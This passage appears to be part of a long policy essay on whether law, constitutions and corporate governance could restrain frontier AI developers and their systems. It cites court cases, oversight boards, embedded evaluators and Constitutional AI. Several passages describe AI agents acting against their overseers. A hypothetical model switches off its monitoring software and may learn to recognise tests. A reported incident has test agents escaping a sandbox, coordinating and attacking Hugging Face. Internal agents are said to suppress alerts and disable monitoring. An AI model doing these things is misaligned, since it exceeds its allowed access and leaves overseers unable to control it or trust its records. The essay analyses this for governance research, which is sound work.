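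Enforcement is weaker still. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and it disputes that the treaty protects people outside US territory. Another state could bring a complaint, but the Committee could only make recommendations. China has signed the treaty but has not ratified it.

### Future generations and the climate cases

Some constitutions protect future generations. Article 20a of Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, mindful of its responsibility towards future generations. Norway's constitution has a similar rule about natural resources. Future people cannot sue, so someone alive must sue for them. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let children challenge logging licences on behalf of unborn generations.

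These clauses mostly concern the environment, so a lawyer would have to argue that a misaligned AI threatens the natural foundations of life. That argument is plausible for extinction, since such a system might take over land, energy and other resources that people need to live. The argument is harder to make for a loss of control that left people alive.

A March 2021 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court suggests a way round this difficulty. The country's climate law set emission cuts up to 2030 but left later cuts largely undecided. The court held that this let the present generation use up most of Germany's remaining emissions allowance, which would force drastic restrictions on people's freedom after 2030. It ruled on that basis, without finding that the state had failed to protect life, and ordered parliament to plan beyond 2030. Parliament did so within months. One could similarly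 argue that a state that permits a reckless AI project today risks everyone's freedom later. The court also held that Article 20a of Germany's constitution obliges legislators to consider sufficiently reliable signs of possible irreversible harm, even when the science is uncertain.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women, who are more likely than most people to die in heatwaves. It held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, in part by failing to set a national limit on emissions, and that other countries' emissions did not excuse it. But the court rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. It also left the Swiss government to choose the remedy, and two months later the Swiss parliament declared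 that the country was already doing enough.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to take such care may have to stop the breach and compensate others. The opinion is not binding, but it interprets legal rules that bind states.

AI resembles climate change in several respects that mattered in these cases. Private companies create a danger that crosses borders, the harm could be permanent, and much of it would fall on people who have no say. The argument for regulation is easier to make for AI in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models, while almost everybody contributes to climate change. A single government can therefore control a large part of the danger from AI.

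The comparison with the climate cases is weakest on scientific agreement. Courts in those cases could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main findings governments approve, and the defendant states did not seriously dispute them. AI has the review by Bengio and colleagues, but it describes continuing disagreement, and researchers' estimates of extinction risk differ enormously. A judge in an AI case would have to choose between experts on the central question of fact.

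Remedies are also harder to design for AI risk than for climate change. Scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes a temperature limit, and a court can check whether a country has a plan to stay within its share. Nobody has a comparable unit for the risk of losing control of AI. A judge could order a government to assess the danger, publish its findings and pass a law by a certain date, but would have little basis for choosing a limit on computing power. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), an American appeals court dismissed a climate claim by young people because it thought judges could not supervise the plan the plaintiffs wanted.

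Delay could also do more harm with AI than with climate change. The Swiss women first petitioned their government in 2016 and won more than seven years later. A ruling that slow can still reduce later warming, but it would be useless if it came after a permanent loss of control over AI. The climate cases are therefore a better model for forcing a passive government to make a plan than for stopping a dangerous project.

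American constitutional law is even less help to someone who wants to force the federal government to act. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had received repeated warnings that a father was beating his son, and the beatings left the boy with severe brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what officials do to people but does not ordinarily require them to protect people from one another. This guarantee therefore does not oblige Congress to regulate frontier AI, although Congress may choose to do so.

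### When regulating a model restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, which may include some of what AI companies make. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how a court would treat a policy requiring companies to get government approval before training or releasing a powerful model, and another allowing the government to classify dangerous AI research as secret. They conclude that both policies can survive in court if Congress drafts them carefully.

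Alex Mark did most of the work on this analysis, supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute describes it as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. The analysis is a useful guide to the obstacles, but its predictions about what courts will do are uncertain.

Whether the First Amendment applies depends on which part of the model a law regulates. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms because engineers write, discuss and teach them. They expect less protection for a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. They think courts would protect most outputs as the user's speech, without giving the model any rights of its own.

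In the best-known case on software and free speech, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without the export licence the government required. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech. An appeals panel later distinguished between source code, which people read, and object code, which only a computer reads. That distinction supports the view that model weights are unprotected, but the case set no binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

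If the First Amendment does apply, the government's task depends on how a court classifies the rule.

| Rule | Likely classification | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that depends on what a model does, such as evading shutdown | Content-neutral | The rule substantially serves an important public interest |
| A licence that depends on what a model writes, such as instructions for a weapon | Content-based | The interest is compelling and the rule restricts little more speech than it must |
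| An order that forbids someone to publish AI research | Classic prior restraint | Publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

The line between conduct and speech is blurred, because a language model acts mainly by producing text. Mark and Scher accept that a court might treat even a test for scheming as a restriction on content. They also describe safeguards that courts require in licensing schemes for speech. Officials must apply clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. The strictest form of precaution reverses this last safeguard by requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe. US courts might therefore strike down a licensing law that took this form if they treated releasing a model as speech.

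Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that courts will accept limits on speech before any disaster has happened. A charity wanted to teach peaceful ways of resolving disputes to two groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court upheld a law against such help without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that the government could restrict an AI model because of harm it might cause in the future.

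*Holder* supports Mark and Scher less than they suggest. The groups in that case existed and had already killed people, whereas nobody has yet seen a misaligned superintelligence. The law also left the charity free to speak about the groups independently. Mark and Scher recognise part of this problem, since they expect some courts to find loss of control too abstract and think a link to biological weapons would be easier to defend.

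Kogan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment* that the outputs of advanced AI systems are protected speech in many important cases, and that the systems are unlikely to pose enough risk to justify restricting that speech. He considers this a benefit, because the First Amendment can then stop unnecessary regulation from holding back important technology.

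The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about which laws Kogan's objection covers. He has the better case against a law that forbids a model to discuss certain subjects. His objection is much weaker against a law that requires a secure sandbox, monitoring of agents or protection of weights from theft, because such a law regulates what a company does with a dangerous system and restricts hardly any speech. The Hugging Face incident also strengthens the government's position. Lawyers had nothing like it to cite when Kogan and Mark wrote in 2025. But it falls far short of showing that extinction is likely, so it would do more to support containment rules than to support a ban on publishing ideas.

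### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

A prior restraint is an order that bars someone from speaking or publishing in advance. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, even when the speaker might lawfully be punished afterwards. In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. The table's demanding test for classic prior restraints comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case.

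*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the rare case in which the government won such an order. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret", an article by Howard Morland. He had pieced together the bomb's design from public sources and interviews. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be what lawyers call "born secret", which means it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never had access to a government document.

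The judge stopped *The Progressive* from publishing the article. He reasoned that free speech could not protect information destructive enough to kill everyone who could speak. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The order remained in force for about six months. Then a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on the order.

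The ruling gives some encouragement to supporters of secrecy for AI research, because the judge allowed a restraint to prevent a catastrophe that was neither certain nor imminent. But governments had tested hydrogen bombs, so everyone knew what they could do. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint for a speculative risk, even an existential one, which is close to Kogan's position. The order also came from a single district judge, in a case that ended before an appeal court could rule, so it is weak support for a secrecy law.

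The case also shows that secrecy is hard to enforce, since the government won in court and still failed to keep the secret. A public trial after a leak may reveal more of the information, and officials often prefer to discipline leakers quietly. AI research would be harder to contain than weapons research because universities and companies in many countries already do it.

Voluntary secrecy avoids the constitutional problem. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues held back some of their results on nuclear fission. One unpublished paper indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. AI companies can also withhold findings without a government order, but outsiders then know less about what the systems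 can do.

### Agencies need authority, evidence and time

Federal agencies also need authorisation from Congress to regulate, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about this. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes. Licensing frontier AI would almost certainly count as a major question, and Mark and Scher find no agency that now has the power to do it.

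President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for securing national defence supplies. Mark and Scher think the Act might let officials collect information about large training runs. They doubt that it lets officials ban the release of a model, because its purpose is to increase the supply of critical goods, not to restrict their use. No court ruled on this before President Trump revoked the order.

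Once an agency has authority, it must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments. For an important rule, the White House budget office may first take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule. The agency must respond to the comments, and the budget office may take another 90 days to review the final version. The reviews and comment period can take up to 360 days in total, not counting the time the agency spends writing the rule and answering comments.

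Congress could shorten this process, and the law already allows agencies to skip public comment for military matters or for "good cause". A 2003 rule, issued without public comment more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let officials revoke the certificates of pilots they considered security risks. An appeals court accepted that there was good cause, because a slower procedure would have left dangerous people free to fly.

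Judges also strike down agency rules they consider arbitrary, for example because officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. An AI regulator would have to explain why it chose a particular test or computing limit and why a particular model failed, which is difficult when researchers disagree about what the tests measure. Congress therefore has a reason to write simple thresholds into the statute, since courts review statutes less strictly than agency rules.

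Due process is a smaller obstacle. The government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Mark and Scher advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A company that has only applied for a licence generally has a weaker claim to a hearing than one that stands to lose its licence.

In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1908 the US Supreme Court let Chicago health officials seize food they believed was rotten and give the owner a chance to contest the decision later. By the same reasoning, an official could suspend a dangerous AI model at once, as long as the company could soon challenge the order.

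### Emergency powers

Governments often regulate only after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that this pattern could be fatal with misaligned AI, and they prefer an approval system that prevents the disaster. But such a system can fail, and officials would then need power to act within hours.

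Existing emergency law is poorly suited to restricting AI. Mark and Scher mention an "Emergency Powers Act" that might let the president do so. They probably mean the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, so it would be awkward to use against a model an American company trained in an American data centre. A president could act without clear authority, as Harry Truman did when he seized steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in 1952 because Congress had not approved the seizure.

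The best argument for granting emergency powers in advance is that legislators who are not frightened can define what counts as an emergency, who may declare it and how a company can appeal. If they wait for an emergency, the executive will either hesitate because its authority is unclear or stretch a law that Congress wrote for something else.

New Humanist warns that fear of AI could damage the rule of law if democracies reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Franklin Roosevelt's wartime record supports the warning. In 1942 he signed an order under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion two years later. Judges may be less willing to resist the government when people are afraid.

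The wartime removals show that limits on emergency powers need to be in place beforehand. Having no emergency law would not necessarily be safer, since Roosevelt acted under pressure and Congress backed him within weeks. Limits set in advance can still fail. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control emergencies that had lasted for decades, but an emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. The president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress normally needs enough votes to override a veto to end one.

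An AI law should reverse this arrangement, so that an emergency ends unless the legislature votes to extend it. New Humanist criticises the EU's AI Act for a related weakness, since the Act requires periodic reviews but sets no expiry date for its rules. Expiry suits emergency orders better than it suits permanent safety rules, which a distracted legislature might let lapse while the danger remained.

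The law should also let officials stop a system without letting them use it. If a government could seize a frontier model and run it for its own purposes, it would gain a powerful tool for surveillance or propaganda, and so would have a motive to declare an emergency.

Emergency powers also cannot be the main protection against existential risk. An emergency is supposed to end, but once people know how to build a dangerous system, the danger may last indefinitely. A government that treated all AI development as an emergency would have a reason never to give up those powers. Emergency powers suit a particular incident, such as AI agents that have escaped and are still running. A lasting danger calls for ordinary legislation that the public can debate, courts can review and voters can change.

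## Could constitutional design restrain the companies that build advanced AI?

Constitutions restrain governments by dividing power among people who can stop one another. A frontier developer may one day hold power on the scale of a government, but ordinary company law exists mainly to protect shareholders. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, addressed this mismatch after Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for its AI model, Claude, in January 2026. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026), he urges AI companies to write constitutions that bind the companies as well as their products.

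Hall describes three kinds of AI dictatorship. A company could grow too powerful for anyone to regulate or compete with. A government could use AI to watch and control its people so closely that opposition became impossible. Or, in the misalignment scenario, an AI system could pursue its own goals and nobody could stop it. As early as 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk by email against a company structure that would let him become a dictator.

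### Why good values are not enough

Hall argues that constitutions work by deterring abuses of power, whatever the ruler's character. One way is to divide power. In the Roman republic, the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others, so anyone who tried to seize control faced a coalition of rivals. A constitution must also outlast the people who made it. Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia in the eighteenth century, believed in religious tolerance and a free press, but nothing obliged his successors to agree with him. Hall asks what would happen to Anthropic's values after a stock market listing, a takeover or a change of leader.

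He also requires the limits on power to be self-enforcing, meaning that the people bound by them do better by obeying them than by breaking them. His example comes from Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of English history. Before 1688, kings often changed the terms of their existing loans. In 1672, for instance, Charles II suspended repayments to his bankers. Lenders came to expect this, which made credit expensive. After the revolution of 1688 drove out James II, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to make major changes to taxes or loan terms.

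No judge could enforce this bargain against the Crown and Parliament, but both had reason to keep it. The king could borrow more cheaply as long as he kept it. If he broke it, he would lose Parliament's money and might lose his throne, as James had. Parliament had committed itself to funding the state, and in return it gained control over public money, which it had strong reason to protect.

Anthropic's document has none of these features. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it. The company could also retrain Claude to approve of whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI's Model Spec has the same weakness, although Hall thinks OpenAI is wise not to call it a constitution.

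Hall is right that the companies control these documents, but the documents could still serve their purpose, which is to shape how the companies' models behave. His more important claim is that nothing else governs the companies well enough either. Drug makers and nuclear operators also run catastrophic risks under ordinary corporate rules, but outsiders can sue them, regulate them or compete with them. Hall fears that a developer with a large enough lead could escape all three pressures, so he wants limits in place before any company gets that far ahead.

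### A board that could delay a release

As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven members, whose only task would be to prevent the three kinds of dictatorship. A contract would guarantee the members access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal discussions. A board vote or a formal petition from employees could delay any deployment by 90 days pending an independent review.

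A hypothetical developer plans to release a model on 1 March. In testing, the model switched off its monitoring software in 4 of 1,000 long tasks. Engineers retrained it, and it didn't do this in the next 1,000 tasks. Some of the engineers suspect it has only learned to recognise the test. A rival is expected to launch in April.

Without the board, these engineers can object, but the managers decide whether to release the model. They have a clean test result and a reason to hurry, so they release it on 1 March. An engineer who still disagrees can resign or, in California, report the danger to the state.

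With the board in place, the company has to hand over both sets of results, and the doubtful engineers can petition for a delay. The release moves to 30 May, which gives outside reviewers time to write tests that the model has not encountered. If the model switches off the monitoring again, the company learns before the release that its repair failed. If it does not, the company has lost three months of sales, worth $3.6 billion at $40 million a day.

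The review might also find a fault that the managers consider minor. Hall's board could delay the model's release but not forbid it, so the company could still release it on 30 May. But the delay would have given the board evidence and time to warn the public, which would make the release harder to defend if something went wrong.

A more serious gap is that "deployment" usually means release to customers. During the 90 days, the company could keep using the model on its own servers, where it might do as much damage. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from a test. A board meant to prevent misalignment would also need power over risky tests and internal use.

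The contract would also have to be self-enforcing. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that breaking it would cost $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers and staff. The expected cost is $2.5 billion, which is less than the $3.6 billion the company would save by ignoring the delay. It has a financial reason to keep the contract only if it puts the chance above 72%.

Ordinary contract law would not help much. Damages compensate the other party for its loss, and the board members would lose nothing if the company released a model early. American courts also tend not to enforce a fixed payment for breach that is plainly a penalty. The board would need a right to ask a judge to block the release, or someone outside the company would need a lasting source of power over it, such as voting shares.

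Hall cites Meta's Oversight Board as a precedent for outside enforcement by contract. He has worked on such oversight at Meta and discloses consulting income from the company. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, which costs the company little, so it is weak evidence that a company would obey a board whose decisions cost it billions.

The employee petition may be the best part of the proposal, because engineers often see a danger before any director does. But it would need to protect the people who sign it, since it would work only if they could sign without fear. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026),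 though OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

### What voluntary promises have been worth

No frontier developer has adopted Hall's board, but developers' other promises give some idea of how long voluntary limits last. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will manage risk as its models improve, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

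Anthropic changed the policy openly, and the new version relies on published risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. But the company removed the promise when keeping it looked burdensome, and nobody outside the company had the power to object. Hall had identified this weakness a month earlier.

In its dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic held to its limits under heavy pressure. According to Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the department demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then named the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American company, and Anthropic sued. The military kept using Claude during the strikes on Iran because the model was too deeply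 embedded in its classified systems to remove.

The limits came from a contract, and the model constitution played no part. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company had told *Time* that models for the military would not necessarily be trained on it. Abiri, a law professor, credits Anthropic for resisting but objects that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's courage. He would leave such questions to legislatures and treaties.

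The dispute also complicates Hall's argument, because the company was acting as a check on the government. An outside board would have made Anthropic less able to abuse its power, but it would not have protected Anthropic from the department. A government that can punish a company for refusing a contract can probably pressure the company's board too.

The promises closest to Hall's proposal came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch training, follow decisions and talk to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what they should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

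More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders proposed some standards in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask companies to use several evaluation organisations that control what they publish, receive no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced the following arrangements.

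| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
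| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Accenture does not meet the letter's conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. METR, a non-profit, is a better fit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other qualities, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

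OpenAI's programme gives outsiders more access than they had before but less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

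Publication is the other point of conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to disclose such limits as essential.

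The right is valuable because readers will at least know the limits of the evidence. The effort took about ten weeks from the first pledge to signed agreements, far less time than most statutes take. But the evaluators can only investigate and publish. The companies choose the evaluators, set the terms and still decide what to train and release.

Outside pressure can give a company's public promises some force, however. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's safety assurances deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If Bonta wins, developers could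 still withdraw their promises, but ignoring a promise they hadn't withdrawn would be very risky. Some companies might therefore promise less.

### Who else could share the power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a broader separation of powers in *The Digital Gorilla*. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, because these systems already screen job applicants, approve loans and select the news people see, often with little human involvement. They do not claim that the systems are conscious or should be legal persons.

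On this view, power can be economic or physical, or it can come from recognised authority or from control over information and the stories people tell. Each actor should be able to check the others. A state can ban an AI system or require a kill switch, a company can limit what the system can do, and people can refuse to use it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues follow James Madison, the American founder who wanted institutions to hold liberty and power in tension. They would have officials monitor shifts in power and decide in advance what would trigger intervention. Central control would increase when AI advances quickly and decrease when rules become rigid.

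This could help a government notice that it was becoming dependent on a few systems. It offers less protection against a misaligned system, because every check on AI in the scheme assumes that people can still ban, limit or refuse the system, which they could not do after losing control of it.

Other scholars focus on who should choose an AI system's values. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, introduces a working group of 13 scholars and practitioners. They define AI constitutionalism as the study and design of processes that could give those values legitimate authority, along with the commitments such processes should produce. The group studies which values to choose, who may choose them and bind a private company to them, how to train models to follow them, and what to do when models diverge from them. It published the agenda in August 2026 and left the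 detailed questions blank as an invitation to other researchers.

The group has therefore not yet proposed a check on companies. Its most useful point is that a list of good values has little effect if the company settles every conflict between them in private. A model constitution might require a system to be helpful and to protect third parties, but what the system does when these conflict depends on who decides which comes first.

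In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model, and researchers trained a model on the resulting list. About half of the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The model showed less bias on nine social measures than one trained on the company's list and did equally well on language and reasoning. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 document ignores this experiment. The experiment shows that public drafting is possible, but a test of bias is little evidence of whether public drafting would make a powerful system safer.

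*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes how a country could keep such a document up to date, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them, marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For a contested provision, the document would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. If one group kept losing, outsiders could see it and ask whether somebody had captured the process.

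To test whether malicious citizens could hijack the process, Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions adopted were harmless. When malicious citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs passed until those citizens made up more than 55% of the population. Even when everyone was honest, the overloaded committee finished with an average backlog of 465 items.

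These results depend on assuming that all the developers are honest, but developers are the people Hall wants to restrain. When at least three quarters of the citizens were malicious, the typical document was entirely harmless if developers held 75% of the seats and entirely harmful if they held 25% or none.

Its own numbers suggest that public participation would not restrain a malicious company that held half the seats. A malicious committee member votes for a harmful provision 95% of the time, and an honest one does so by mistake 15% of the time. If all 25 developers were malicious and all 25 citizens were honest, the provision would get about 24 votes from developers and 4 from citizens, which is more than the 25 it needs.

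### Whether rivals would follow

A company that accepts a 90-day delay may lose customers to one that does not. Hall answers that a good constitution might not slow a company down, because talented researchers may prefer to work where nobody can misuse what they build. The first company to accept outside review could also embarrass the others into following. If neither is enough, Hall suggests, a company could promise to accept outside reviewers who can halt its work, once its main rivals do the same.

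A conditional promise removes the danger of being the only company to slow down. Suppose that two developers would each lose $3 billion by accepting delays alone but almost nothing if both accepted them. Neither will commit unconditionally, but each can safely sign a promise that takes effect only if the other signs too. Some developers may want such a bargain. Hall reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would rethink the pace of development if he knew his peers felt the same.

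Hall's condition rewards a rival for joining, but the condition in Anthropic's revised scaling policy does not. Anthropic will pause only if it has a significant lead, which offers rivals nothing for slowing down. If every company adopted that rule, at most the leader would ever pause.

But conditional promises can leave everyone waiting. Each company can say that it is ready and blame the others, and a new competitor that never signed gives all of them an excuse to withdraw. The companies also have to agree on what counts as an equivalent commitment. Altman endorsed Amodei's pledge within days, which supports Hall's view that a first mover can set a standard, but OpenAI's programme was then narrower than the pledge. Companies can announce a matching commitment much faster than they can carry it out, so somebody needs to inspect both sides.

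Hall compares the idea to arms control, where states accept limits if their rivals do. The comparison is fair, but companies, unlike states, are subject to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. A joint promise to delay releases might break that law unless a government permitted it. A statute that bound every developer would avoid this problem.

### When the system acts on its own

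These checks, whether a board, an evaluator or a rival's conditional promise, can affect misalignment only by changing what people at a company decide to train, test or release.

The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI has said that the attack shows agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both statements can be true, since people still decided how to test the agents and how closely to watch them. An outside board with power over tests could have insisted on a better sandbox. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. An evaluator watching the tests might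 have noticed those signs.

Once an agent is loose, the same board can do much less. It can tell the company to switch the agent off, but a body that meets to vote on 90-day delays is poorly suited to handling an attack that lasts a few days. It also depends on the company's monitoring. According to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, the board may be reading records that they have altered.

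Hall's employee petition could weaken in a similar way. It relies on engineers who understand the model well enough to be alarmed. As developers hand more of their research to AI systems, fewer people will have seen the evidence for themselves.

A company's board cannot restrain a system that the company can no longer stop. The English settlement worked because the king needed money that Parliament could withhold, and because he could lose his throne. A misaligned system that could obtain its own money and computing power, and copy itself to new servers, would not depend on anyone in that way. Hall in effect accepts this limit by insisting on action before the capability arrives.

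Perhaps institutions could restrain AI systems directly, if many of them had to operate under common rules. Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, built a small simulated country to try this. Its 17 AI agents included ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. Each agent had an invented past, with traumas, fears and hidden motives. They debated and passed laws over ten sessions while facing a 40% budget shortfall and then a water shortage with rumours of corruption.

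The experimenters varied the voting system, the country's charter and the style of debate. The weaker charter had few rules, while the stronger one added principles, such as protecting minority participation and prioritizing public welfare, to the instructions of the legislators and the prime minister. In some runs, an AI mediator looked for compromises. A program then searched the agents' speeches and bills for signs of a power grab, such as a proposal to ban the opposition from a debate, and combined these signs into an index.

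| Institutions | Power-seeking index | Change in citizens' welfare | Policies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak charter, free debate | 1.85 | −0.21 | 2 |
| Strong charter, free debate | 0.92 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Strong charter, mediated debate | 0.45 | 0.18 | 9 |

The stronger charter halved the index, and adding the mediator brought the total reduction to about 75%. Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that institutional design can align societies of AI agents, but admit that they ran each version only a few times and that their index can miss subtle manipulation.

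A deeper problem with the index is that it counted what the agents said, while the strong charter told them what to value. An agent that kept the same aims but described them more politely would have scored better. None of the agents could have escaped the simulation or overpowered the others, and their power-seeking came from a script rather than from faulty training. The experiment shows that instructions and a mediator change how language models play politicians, but it provides almost no evidence about a capable system disposed to break the rules.

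The July attack is a less controlled but more realistic test. OpenAI had in effect divided its agents' power by having them work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and hundreds of them joined in. Dividing power among AI agents restrains them only if some of them will resist the others, or if people keep them apart in a way the agents cannot undo. An outside board could require such a barrier before a test began, but could not put one up after the agents had got through.

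## Can AI systems be built to obey a constitution or the law?

If nobody can reliably restrain a capable AI system from outside, its training would have to keep it within limits. Developers already use model constitutions for this purpose, and some lawyers want systems to obey the law as well. Both approaches require engineers to make systems follow written rules even when nobody is watching.

### How a document enters training

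A model constitution affects the model only when the developer uses it to produce or grade training examples. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the approved ones more likely.

Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. In the first, researchers take a model trained to follow any instruction and give it harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model drafts an answer. A copy of the model critiques the draft against one principle picked at random from the constitution, such as that answers should not encourage illegal behaviour, and the first model revises its answer in response. After several rounds, each with a new principle, the researchers train a new model on the revised answers.

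In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to the same request, and a model acting as judge picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle written by people. These choices become training data for reinforcement learning, which rewards the new model for answers like the preferred ones.

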